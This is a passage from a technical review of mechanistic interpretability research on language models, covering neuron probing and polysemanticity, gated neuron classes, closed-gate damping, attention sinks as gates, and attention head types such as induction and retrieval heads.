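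*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) identified the French neurons by sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether the input has some property from a network's internal activity. A sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons. If it succeeds with $k = 1$, a single neuron is enough to tell French text from other text. If it succeeds only with a larger $k$, the feature is probably spread over several neurons. The paper reports that this is typical of early layers.

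Most current models use gated neurons, whose activation is $f(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the same inputs. When $g$ is large, $f(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

A gated neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input points along the sum of its two sets of weights, and strongly negative when it points along their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each gated neuron as two detectors, one for each sign. A neuron that seems to mean two things may just be responding to one pattern with positive activations and another with negative ones. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B counted the two signs, or "poles", separately for the same reason.

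### When a probe finds a detector that isn't there

A probe's success doesn't show that it has found a detector. Ye and colleagues ran a standard set of sparse probing tasks on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probes on its neurons reached an average score of 0.827, close to the 0.846 for a sparse autoencoder's features, but probes on a copy of the model with random weights reached 0.798. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.876 for neurons and 0.837 for random weights. Random weights scramble the input without destroying the information in it, so a probe can often recover a property that the network never learned to detect.

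Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a unit scores a random example of the bigram above a random example of something else. The best single neurons averaged 0.988, which is nearly perfect, but the text that activated them most strongly almost never contained the bigram. They ran the same check on transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few units active at a time. Transcoder units passed this check for 75.6% of the bigrams.

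Because phrases are rare, a neuron can score well as a detector for a phrase without being specific to it. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and a neuron is active on 99% of its occurrences and on 1% of all other tokens. The neuron separates the phrase from random text almost perfectly, but only about one in a thousand of its activations falls on the phrase. Calling the neuron a detector for the phrase requires knowing both how often it is active when the phrase is present and how often the phrase is present when it is active.

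Selectivity tests are meant to measure the second number. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) compares the selectivity of each neuron in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, with what chance would produce. The title refers to the idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Some neurons were more selective than chance would produce, but their selectivity was only moderate.

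Statistical significance alone says little about how selective a neuron is. Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons tied to parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. They took beginnings of sentences and kept those where ten completions by another model all agreed with the original text on the next word's part of speech. For each neuron, they counted how often it was among the top contributors before a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb, and kept it if a chi-squared test showed that the counts differed from the overall mix:

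$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the observed count for category $i$ and $E_i$ is the expected count. Suppose the four categories are equally common and a neuron appears 100,000 times, 25,500 of them before nouns, 24,500 before verbs and 25,000 before each of the others. Then $\chi^2$ is 20, far above the cut-off of 7.8, although the neuron hardly favours nouns. As a better check, Norouzi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the next word's part of speech from which of the selected neurons were contributing, and report that it worked reliably on new sentences. But they chose neurons by their contribution to the next word, so at least some of them probably help to produce a noun rather than detect anything noun-like in the text.

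### Neurons with several meanings

For several years, most evidence suggested that neurons were usually polysemantic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, compared random neurons with random features from a sparse autoencoder. In a sample of 50 of each, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts, and the features also did better in a comparison of 100 of each. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a one-layer model whose 512 neurons yielded tens of thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. If those features are real, most detectors in that model are combinations of neurons.

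In 2023, a language model wrote and tested descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and the results seemed to confirm this. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpreted, meaning that their descriptions captured more than half the variance in their activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and real activity.

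A low score can mean that the neuron has several meanings, that the description is bad, or that the model making the predictions is bad. Feldhus and Kopf note that these descriptions are often too broad, and that the method uses one opaque model to judge another. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that describe a neuron in a single pass struggle to capture several concepts. They propose having several AI agents work on the description.

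A neuron can also respond weakly to different patterns from those that activate it strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one unit's examples can be told apart from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest examples, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activity, because a neuron's weaker activations fall into several clusters, each coherent by itself. A description based only on the strongest examples can therefore be right about those and miss most of what the neuron responds to. In InceptionV1's curve detectors, by contrast, moderate activations just come from poorer examples of curves.

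The recent case for neurons depends partly on this distinction. In their November 2026 study *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, Curt Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to Shilov and colleagues, short descriptions could predict the strong activations of its neurons. Cammarata, another co-author, suggests that neurons that seem to have several meanings generalise repeatedly from one pattern to related ones. On that view, the V-shaped contour neuron in InceptionV1 has one pattern that covers cats, cars and flames. This is plausible for some neurons, but almost any list of examples could fit if "related" is defined loosely enough. The explanation therefore needs a test like the one for curve detectors, where a proposed pattern predicts the response to images made for the purpose.

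Other evidence for neurons doesn't depend on descriptions. Ye and colleagues found that neurons and sparse autoencoder features scored in a similar range on all eight of their interpretability measures. Neurons were better at keeping a simple concept, such as words that start with S, in one unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked how many transcoder features nearly match a single neuron in both the pattern they read and the pattern they write.

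In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, copies of neurons made up 5.9% to 37.1% of transcoder features, with larger shares in larger models. They accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of feature activations because they are active over ten times as often as other features. The difference between these two counts explains why Ye and colleagues could report that most transcoder features have no close match among the neurons, while Shabalin and Piotrowski call many features "neurons in disguise". When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were copies. Features that were not copies often stayed close to their random starting values, so they are doubtful evidence about the model.

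Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a small trained correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although transcoders reproduced the layer's raw output better. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore seems irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

Neurons aren't always the better detectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski found few copies in early layers, perhaps because neurons there have more meanings. In layer 22, Gemma 3 4B has no neuron for the colour red. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings activate, and transcoder features that mix two to four neurons isolate the colour much more cleanly. Bigrams also remain a problem, though less so in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each token. In one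 such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases. The evidence supports treating strong activations of later neurons as detections of one pattern, but not every activation of every neuron.

### Detectors that the output does not depend on

A unit can detect a pattern reliably and still make no difference to the answer. To check for this, Arora and colleagues measure two things. A set of units is faithful if the model behaves normally when everything outside the set is mean-ablated, and complete if ablating the set itself destroys the behaviour. For a measure $m$ of the behaviour, such as the gap between the scores of "is" and "are", faithfulness is

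$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the value with only the set left intact, $m(M)$ the value for the whole model and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with everything ablated. A perfect set scores 1. For completeness, the set itself is the part that goes, so a perfect set scores 0. The 200 neurons for verb agreement did almost perfectly on both.

An earlier study located 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copy these neurons and respond to similar combinations of the two numbers being added. Ablating those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, so the model clearly depends on them for this task.

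The Dallas question gives a mixed result. Arora and colleagues' method found 257 neurons that seemed to matter, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups. They multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's answer for five of the groups, but not for the sixth, whose neurons have descriptions that mostly concern states in general. Other neurons may do the same job as that group, or the model may represent that the question is about a state without needing that to reach "Austin". The descriptions were also a poor guide to how the model used some neurons. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons had the description "words ending in 'un'".

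Some neurons matter on so many different prompts that they probably don't detect any one pattern. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were among the most important in their layers on more than a fifth of all prompts. They removed these neurons from the neuron groups after the search finished.

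## Gating: units that control other signals

A gate multiplies another signal by a number, and that number decides how much of the signal passes. At 0 nothing passes, at 1 the signal passes unchanged, and at 2 it doubles. Detectors and triggers add their inputs together and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose a unit reads a control $c$ and a signal $s$:

| $c$ | $s$ | Gate: $c \times s$ | Detector: ReLU($c + s - 1.5$) | Trigger: ReLU($c + s - 0.5$) |
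|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

When the control is off, the gate blocks even a strong signal, while the detector and the trigger let it through. When the control is on, the gate also passes negative signals, which the other two block. Switching the control on always adds 1 to the output of a detector or trigger that is already above its threshold, but it changes the gate's output by more when the signal is stronger. One can therefore test for gating by varying the control at several signal strengths and checking whether its effect grows in proportion to the signal.

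The veto that Clancy's scheme omits works by subtraction. A strong enough veto silences a neuron, as a closed gate would, but a weaker one lowers the neuron's summed input by a fixed amount instead of scaling it.

Many researchers also use "gate" for an ordinary threshold. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), for example, uses it for the nonlinearity of each neuron in the language model Phi-2. Phi-2's residual stream has an average direction that stays the same from text to text. Removing the stream's component along this direction made neurons activate more often, and amplifying it made them activate less often. Equally large changes in other directions had far smaller effects. The neurons' thresholds come mostly from their weights' response to this direction, not from the constant $b$. This response raises the thresholds of many neurons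 at once, but only by adding a term to each neuron's input.

### The gated neuron

ReLU($t$) equals $t$ multiplied by a switch that is 1 when $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron therefore uses the same weighted sum as the signal and as the test of whether the signal passes. A gated neuron computes two sums from different weights and adds this to the residual stream:

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

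Here $x$ is the rescaled stream. Swish is close to $t$ when $t$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $t$ is very negative. In between it dips below zero, to about −0.28. Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models use Swish, and Gemma models use a similar function called GELU.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. The first represents how strongly the context suggests a verb comes next, and the second how strongly the model favours the word "review". A neuron has $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$, so the first dimension controls its gate, and $w_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{out}} = (0, 1)$, so it reads from and writes to the second.

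| Stream $x$ | Gate sum | After Swish | Signal | Change to "review" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | +5.72 |
| (3, −2) | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| (−6, 2) | −6 | −0.01 | 2 | −0.03 |

If the context calls for a verb, the neuron strengthens whatever leaning the model already has, towards "review" or away from it. If the context mildly disfavours a verb, the neuron slightly weakens that leaning, and if it strongly disfavours one, the neuron does almost nothing. Ignoring the rescaling, a "review" signal of strength $s$ becomes

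$$s\,(1 + \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x))$$

so the neuron multiplies a signal that is already in the stream.

Not every gated neuron controls another signal. When the gate is open, the neuron's two sums play nearly the same role, which is why Shabalin and Piotrowski could treat a gated neuron as two detectors. Neither sum can then be identified as the control. Calling a neuron a gate makes most sense if its output lies along a direction it reads, because then it has an existing signal to control.

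### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort neurons by this property. They use the cosine between weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, and count anything beyond ±0.5 as clearly different from zero. Only the size of the cosine between gate and output matters, because reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips its sign without changing the neuron's behaviour.

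| Cosine of input and output | Gate aligned with output | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The "review" neuron above performs conditional enrichment. If its output were reversed, it would perform conditional depletion and weaken or reverse the model's leaning when a verb is expected. An enrichment neuron reads "review" through both sets of input weights and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes it. A proportional-change neuron uses "review" for its gate and output, and "verb expected" as its signal. It promotes "review" if a verb is expected and suppresses it if not. An orthogonal-output neuron writes in a direction it doesn't read.

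This method uses only the weights, so it takes less than a minute per model and classifies every neuron. Gerstner and Schütze applied it to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In the early-middle layers of all 12, conditional enrichment is the most common class among neurons that write along a direction they read. The median cosine between input and output weights is positive in these layers and falls below zero by the end of the network, as depletion becomes more common.

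In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, rising to about 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of those neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In OLMo-7B, the share that write along a direction they read is about 45%. That model has 352,256 neurons, and the classes are very unequal in size:

| Class in OLMo-7B | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
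| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

Two of the six classes hold about 89% of the neurons, and the "pure" kinds of enrichment and depletion, where one direction serves as gate, signal and output, are very rare. Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that conditional enrichment neurons help build up the representation of a concept, such as adding "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that depletion neurons remove attributes that the model doesn't need for the next word. This hypothesis is to be tested later by ablation.

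### Between the prototypes

The cut-off affects these shares a lot. In the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo-7B's stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, yet a neuron whose input and output have a cosine of 0.4 still counts as "orthogonal output". When Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines, they found no cluster at zero, where truly orthogonal neurons would lie. Many of the neurons in that class belonged to clusters centred above or below zero. The 25% figure for Llama-3.2-3B therefore probably underestimates how many neurons respond to a signal by changing it.

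Few neurons are close to the prototypes at the other end, either. A perfect conditional enrichment neuron would have a cosine of 1 between input and output, but the main cluster is well below that. Few neurons simply turn a signal up or down, and most add something related to their input. The classes could be separate clusters or regions of a continuum.

A second difficulty is that the gate may not test a separate condition. Suppose $w_{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{in}} = (0, 1)$. These vectors are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with a concept that points along $(1, 1)$, so the neuron checks for the same concept twice. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. If both weight vectors were $(1, 0)$, a strong positive activation would be possible wherever the input's first coordinate is positive, which is half the plane. With perpendicular weights, both coordinates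 have to be positive, which halves the region and makes the neuron more selective.

In one conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B, both the gate and the signal respond to signs that the next word is "well". Its strongest activation comes after an "Oh" that is followed by "well". The neuron is a gate if classified by its weights, but it behaves like a detector of one concept that also promotes the matching word. Some neurons probably do use their gate for an independent condition, but the cosines between the weight vectors aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

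A neuron's weights can also be a misleading guide to what it usually does. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) records how often each combination of signs occurs for the gate sum and the signal over 20 million tokens of text. One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B writes "again", while its gate and input weights both point towards "not again". Its gate sum is positive and its signal negative in 67.7% of cases, although the similarity of the gate and input weights would suggest that the two sums usually have the same sign. In those cases the neuron pushes against "again", and the next word is usually something like "meanwhile" or "instead".

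Both sums are negative in 17.3% of cases, including many where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". Their product is then positive, so the neuron makes "again" more likely, even though it is classified as a depletion neuron based on its weights. These activations reach at most 1.58, while the extremes across all cases are 3.48 and −5.12, so a tool that shows only the strongest activations would miss them.

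### What closed gates do

Because Swish dips below zero, a closed gate still lets a little of the signal through with its sign reversed, as in the third row of the "review" example. Each neuron with a closed gate has a small effect, but most gates are closed at any given moment. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested the combined effect of these neurons.

They started from a finding by Patrawala and colleagues in 2025. In five of seven families of language models, what one layer adds to the residual stream points slightly against what the previous layer added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Patrawala and colleagues interpreted this as a kind of editing, in which each layer proposes features and the next layer rejects the unsuitable ones. To find out which neurons are responsible, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's contribution, $v$, from the input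 of the next feed-forward layer. They then split what the next layer writes along $v$, relative to the size of $v$, into three parts:

$$A + C - D$$

$A$ is attention's contribution. $C$ is what the feed-forward layer writes along $v$ even when $v$ is absent from its input, and $D$, the damping, is how much less it writes because $v$ is present. The two layers cancel if $D$ is larger than $A + C$. In OLMo-1B, $C$ stayed between 0.12 and 0.18 throughout training, while $D$ grew from 0.004 to 0.304.

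In all ten gated models examined, most or all of the damping came from neurons with closed gates whose output points at least partly along their input. Between 53% and 91% of middle-layer neurons meet this criterion, which is looser than a cosine of 0.5. Such neurons amplify their input when the gate is open and subtract a little of it when the gate is closed, and 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token. The damping also wasn't selective, since the feed-forward layer damped the same layer's contribution from a different token slightly more than the contribution it had just received. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that layers reject particular features.

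They then gradually removed the negative part of Swish while continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average cosine between adjacent layers went from −0.184 to +0.021, but ended at −0.170 in an otherwise identical run with Swish unchanged. Three repetitions gave nearly the same result, and a single run with Llama-3.2-1B had the same outcome. This is good evidence that closed gates cause the cancellation, at least in small models. The altered models predicted text noticeably worse, so the negative part may be useful, though the models might have recovered with more training.

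This result changes how to interpret the six classes. "Conditional enrichment" describes what a neuron does when its gate is open, but on most tokens such a neuron weakly removes what it reads. The result doesn't show whether these neurons build up concepts when their gates are open, as Gerstner and Schütze proposed. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, a later study by Gerstner and colleagues found that neurons whose output opposes their input also have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

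### The disagreement over depletion

Depletion neurons, which remove what they read, appear mostly in the late layers of gated models, but studies of older models without gates found them in early layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) reports that in GPT-2 and Pythia models, nearly all the neurons that are active most of the time have input and output weights pointing in almost opposite directions. These neurons lie mainly in the first quarter of the network. Voita and colleagues found neurons in early layers of OPT that detect a particular token and then suppress it, but they didn't compare the neurons' input and output weights, so these may not be depletion neurons in the same sense.

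Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure. The models also differ in age, training data and other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that gating is the cause. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan's results offer a more specific explanation. Pythia-160m and two GPT-2 models also damp what the previous layer wrote, but they do it with active neurons whose output opposes their input. These ordinary neurons need opposed weights to subtract what they read, whereas a gated neuron can do so with aligned weights because some signal leaks through its closed gate.

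If that is right, both kinds of network weaken signals in their earlier layers, but with weights of opposite sign. Part of the disagreement would then be about how a role is implemented, not where it occurs. The explanation is incomplete, since OPT-1.3B shows no such damping in the measured layers, and the depletion neurons at the end of gated models remain unexplained.

### Switches and indicators

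A neuron can be active exactly when a network changes its behaviour but not cause the change. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) describes such a neuron, N2123, in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small. It is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, mostly where the next word is hard to predict. When it is, four other neurons are nearly always active, and together they push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". Fifteen more neurons become active in some of these cases.

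N2123 indicates when the model is using a separate way of processing difficult tokens, but other parts of the network control the switch. Setting N2123 to zero changes the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.1%. Removing the whole group of 20 neurons raises perplexity by only 2.1%.

### Switching attention heads off

Attention heads don't need a gated neuron to be controlled. A head turns its scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ for the available tokens into weights by the softmax function:

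$$A_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2} + \dots + e^{S_n}}$$

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't give zero weight to every token, but it can put nearly all its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. In many models this is the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that for the median head in GPT-2 medium, the vector that the head copies from the first token is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

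Suppose a head reads ten ordinary tokens, each with a score of 0, and the first token has a score of 2.3. The first token then gets half the weight. If a neuron in an earlier layer adds 2 to the first token's score, that token's weight rises to 88%, and the other ten share 12% instead of 50%. The head's output falls to about a quarter of its previous size, while the ordinary tokens keep the same proportions among themselves. The neuron only adds a number to a score, but the softmax turns this addition into multiplication. A network without gated neurons can therefore still have gates. (Entropy neurons do something similar to the final output scores.)

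Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons with this effect by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the weights with which a head scores the first token. They tested one high-scoring neuron, in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium, by deleting its contribution from the input of only one head in layer 5. Without the neuron's positive activation, the head gave less weight to the first token and the head's output grew. This test is more convincing than switching the neuron off, since it isolates the connection that is supposed to do the gating. They show five more examples.

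Such neurons seem to be rare, at least those with a strong individual effect. Gerstner and Schütze applied the same measure to OLMo-7B with a cut-off of 0.71 and found 21 neurons that deactivate heads, 17 of them in the depletion class, and none that activate heads. A lower cut-off would raise the count, and a head may respond to many weak influences instead of one strong one.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) supports the second possibility for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The paper ranks neurons by how strongly their weights feed into five such heads in GPT-2. Ablating the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the heads' benefit. Ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size. This isn't a direct test of gating, because the connections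 include ones that affect what a head looks for and copies as well as ones that might switch it off. Still, the results suggest that looking for a single controlling neuron per head will miss most of the control.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its content. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of attention in Llama-3 405B goes to the first token, as cited in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025). The usual interpretation is that attending to the first token has almost no effect, and that heads do it when they have no useful output to add.

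Evidence from pruning fits this. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by the average attention weight it places on the first token. Ablating high-scoring heads had little effect on the model, especially in deeper layers. But a head with a high average over many texts could be useless, or it could be dormant on most texts and important on a few.

The sink in GPT-2 depends more on position than on which token comes first. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) measures how much attention weight tokens in the second half of a text give to the first position. Deleting the first token's embedding, the vector that encodes which token it is, left this weight at 99.7% of normal. Zeroing a constant that each head adds when computing what to look for weakened the sink substantially. Because this constant is the same for every text, GPT-2's heads seem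 to be partly switched off by default, and the content of a text has to overcome this.

*BOS Summary* (2026) reports that the content of the first token does matter in another way. Its method makes the first token's representation carry information about the prompt, and was tested on models including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which read both text and images. Attention to the first token fell in every setting, and later layers gave more weight to the prompt. The two results are compatible if a good sink can be any token that carries nothing specific, since deleting GPT-2's first token doesn't add information at that position. Changing the first token may instead disrupt the pattern that heads use to find it.

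If sinks exist because heads need a way to switch off, then a network with a better way to switch off shouldn't need them. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by building a gate into attention. The gate multiplies the head's output by values computed from the current token:

$$o' = g(x) \odot o$$

Here $o$ is the head's normal output, $g(x)$ is the gate and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink when the gate depended on the current token and most of its values were close to zero. This held for both a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. Gating also improved performance, partly because it adds a nonlinear step between two linear ones, which lets attention compute more complicated functions.

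This is probably the best evidence that sinks act as gates, because the designers changed only how heads switch off, and the trained network no longer formed sinks. The comparison also shows why gates are hard to count. In the gated design, every head is built with a gate, whereas in GPT-2 the same control comes from a softmax, a constant and many small contributions from neurons. A count of gating neurons would be low for both networks, even though both control their heads.

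## Context mixing: units that gather information across the input

Context mixing means combining information from different positions in the input. In a transformer, attention heads do this. Some heads copy from a single token, while others average over hundreds.

### Attention weights and their breadth

For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It scores each available token by how well that token's key matches the query of the current token,

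$$S_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key. The softmax turns these scores into weights $A_1, \dots, A_n$, and the head adds the following to the current token's stream:

$$z = A_1v_1 + A_2v_2 + \dots + A_nv_n$$

Queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and values determine what it is.

The usual measure of a head's breadth is the entropy of its weights:

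$$H = -\sum_i A_i \ln A_i$$

The quantity $e^H$ is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of tokens the head attends to. It equals 1 if one token has all the weight and $n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. Suppose two heads attend to the same five tokens, whose values are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Both heads give the last four tokens a score of 0, but they score the first token differently.

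| Head | Score of first token | Weight of first token | Weight of each other token | $e^H$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 97.4% | 0.7% | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Broad | 0.5 | 29.2% | 17.7% | 4.9 | 0.53 |

The narrow head nearly copies the first token's value, 0. The broad head comes close to the average of all five, 0.6.

Attention sinks can distort this measure. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found that 60% of their attention weight went to sinks. If a head puts 60% of its weight on a sink and spreads the rest evenly over 100 words, $e^H$ is about 12, although it is averaging 100 words. It makes sense to remove the sinks before computing the entropy.

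Entropy also doesn't show whether a head reads the relevant tokens. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in a long text, scores heads by

$$B = \frac{M e^H}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of items to count, $M$ is the total weight on them, and $H$ is the entropy of how that weight is divided among them. With ten items and a total weight of 0.8, a head scores 0.8 if it covers them equally and 0.08 if it reads only one. The ablations support a role for heads with high scores in producing the count when the model answers at once. When the model reasons step by step, heads that target one item at a time help it find the next item.

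### Previous-token, induction and membership-testing heads

Most researchers classify heads by testing for a particular attention pattern. The simplest type is the previous-token head, which puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. Researchers find these heads by averaging the weight that each head gives to the preceding position.

If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and makes it more likely as the next word. In the standard account, this depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has already added information about "Marie" to the residual stream at "Curie". The induction head's query matches that information.

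The test for induction uses 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, so that knowledge of ordinary language is no help. For each token $r'_i$ in the second half, the right place to attend is $r_{i+1}$, the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Here $a$ is the head's attention weight. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, average this score over 1,000 random sequences and scale it to lie between 0 and 1.

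A third type of attention head responds to repetition without completing a pattern. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, wrote 100 sets of three sentences. In each set, one sentence repeats a word such as "doctor", one repeats nothing, and one replaces the second "doctor" with "physician". In four heads of GPT-2 small, a repeated word gave its first occurrence 51 to 146 times the attention that non-repeated words gave to a random earlier position. The highest ratio among the other heads was 2.7.

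Balogh then kept the text at 200 tokens, varied how many different tokens it contained and added tokens that had not appeared before. He counted a false alarm when a head gave the earlier text more than 0.1 of its total attention. One of the four heads, in layer 3, produced a false alarm every time, like the ordinary heads used as controls. Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends broadly to earlier text, leaving three "membership-testing" heads.

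Two of these are convincing, with false alarms on at most 4% of new tokens. The third raised false alarms 63% of the time when the text had 5 different tokens, 97% with 20, and always with 50 or more. On most real texts, that test did not distinguish it from the controls. Its label is based mainly on its preference for repeated words, which the reclassified head also showed, so a stricter standard might count only two.

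None of the heads that Balogh identified had more than one of the three labels:

| Type in GPT-2 small | Heads | Layers, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership-testing | 3 | 0–1 |
| Previous-token | 11 | 2–6 |
| Induction | 16 | 5–11 |
| None of these | 114 | |

The three tests label only 21% of the model's 144 heads, and a label doesn't cover everything a head does. Mean-ablating the membership-testing heads raised perplexity by 13.0% on sentences without repeated words, compared with 9.3% on sentences with repeats.

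### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy a specific piece of information from far back in the text. Researchers identify them by hiding a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and asking the model about it. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes the original test, in which a head scores a point whenever the model outputs a word from the needle and the head's largest weight is on that word in the needle. The head's score is its points divided by the needle's length in tokens, and it needs an average score of only 0.01 to qualify.

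By this standard, 183 of the 1,024 heads in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B are retrieval heads in at least one of five languages, and 84 of them are in all five. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) uses a simpler score with a threshold of 0.1 and finds 47 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Across the four models it tests, 4.1% to 8.5% of heads meet that threshold. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) also finds strong retrieval in a small minority of heads, while most rely on nearby text or on attention sinks.

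The model clearly needs some of these heads. When Bayram masked the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, accuracy at finding the needle fell from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. It is less clear which of the 87 matter. Bayram also identified heads with a stricter score, based on attention from the words of the answer back to the needle. The new set and the original shared 47% of their heads in OLMo-2-7B and only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B.

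Changing the task also identifies a different set of heads. Patel and colleagues put the text to be retrieved in one language and asked for the answer in another, then looked for heads that attend to the word whose translation the model is writing. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the 15 strongest of these heads were also among the 15 strongest English retrieval heads. Masking the top 25 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on two multilingual reasoning tests by 37.3 points on average, compared with 19.5 points for the top 25 ordinary retrieval heads. If each new test identifies a partly new set of heads, the number of head types may depend largely on how many tests researchers invent.

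Retrieval over long distances also seems to depend on shared words. In Oskin's experiments, when a question described a passage without repeating its words, models found the passage 95% of the time if it was near the question. In texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the success rate fell to between 0% and 16% for every model tested, including one with 70 billion parameters.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

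Function-vector heads are defined by their output rather than by which tokens they attend to. They matter for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. For example, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, up:" should answer "down".

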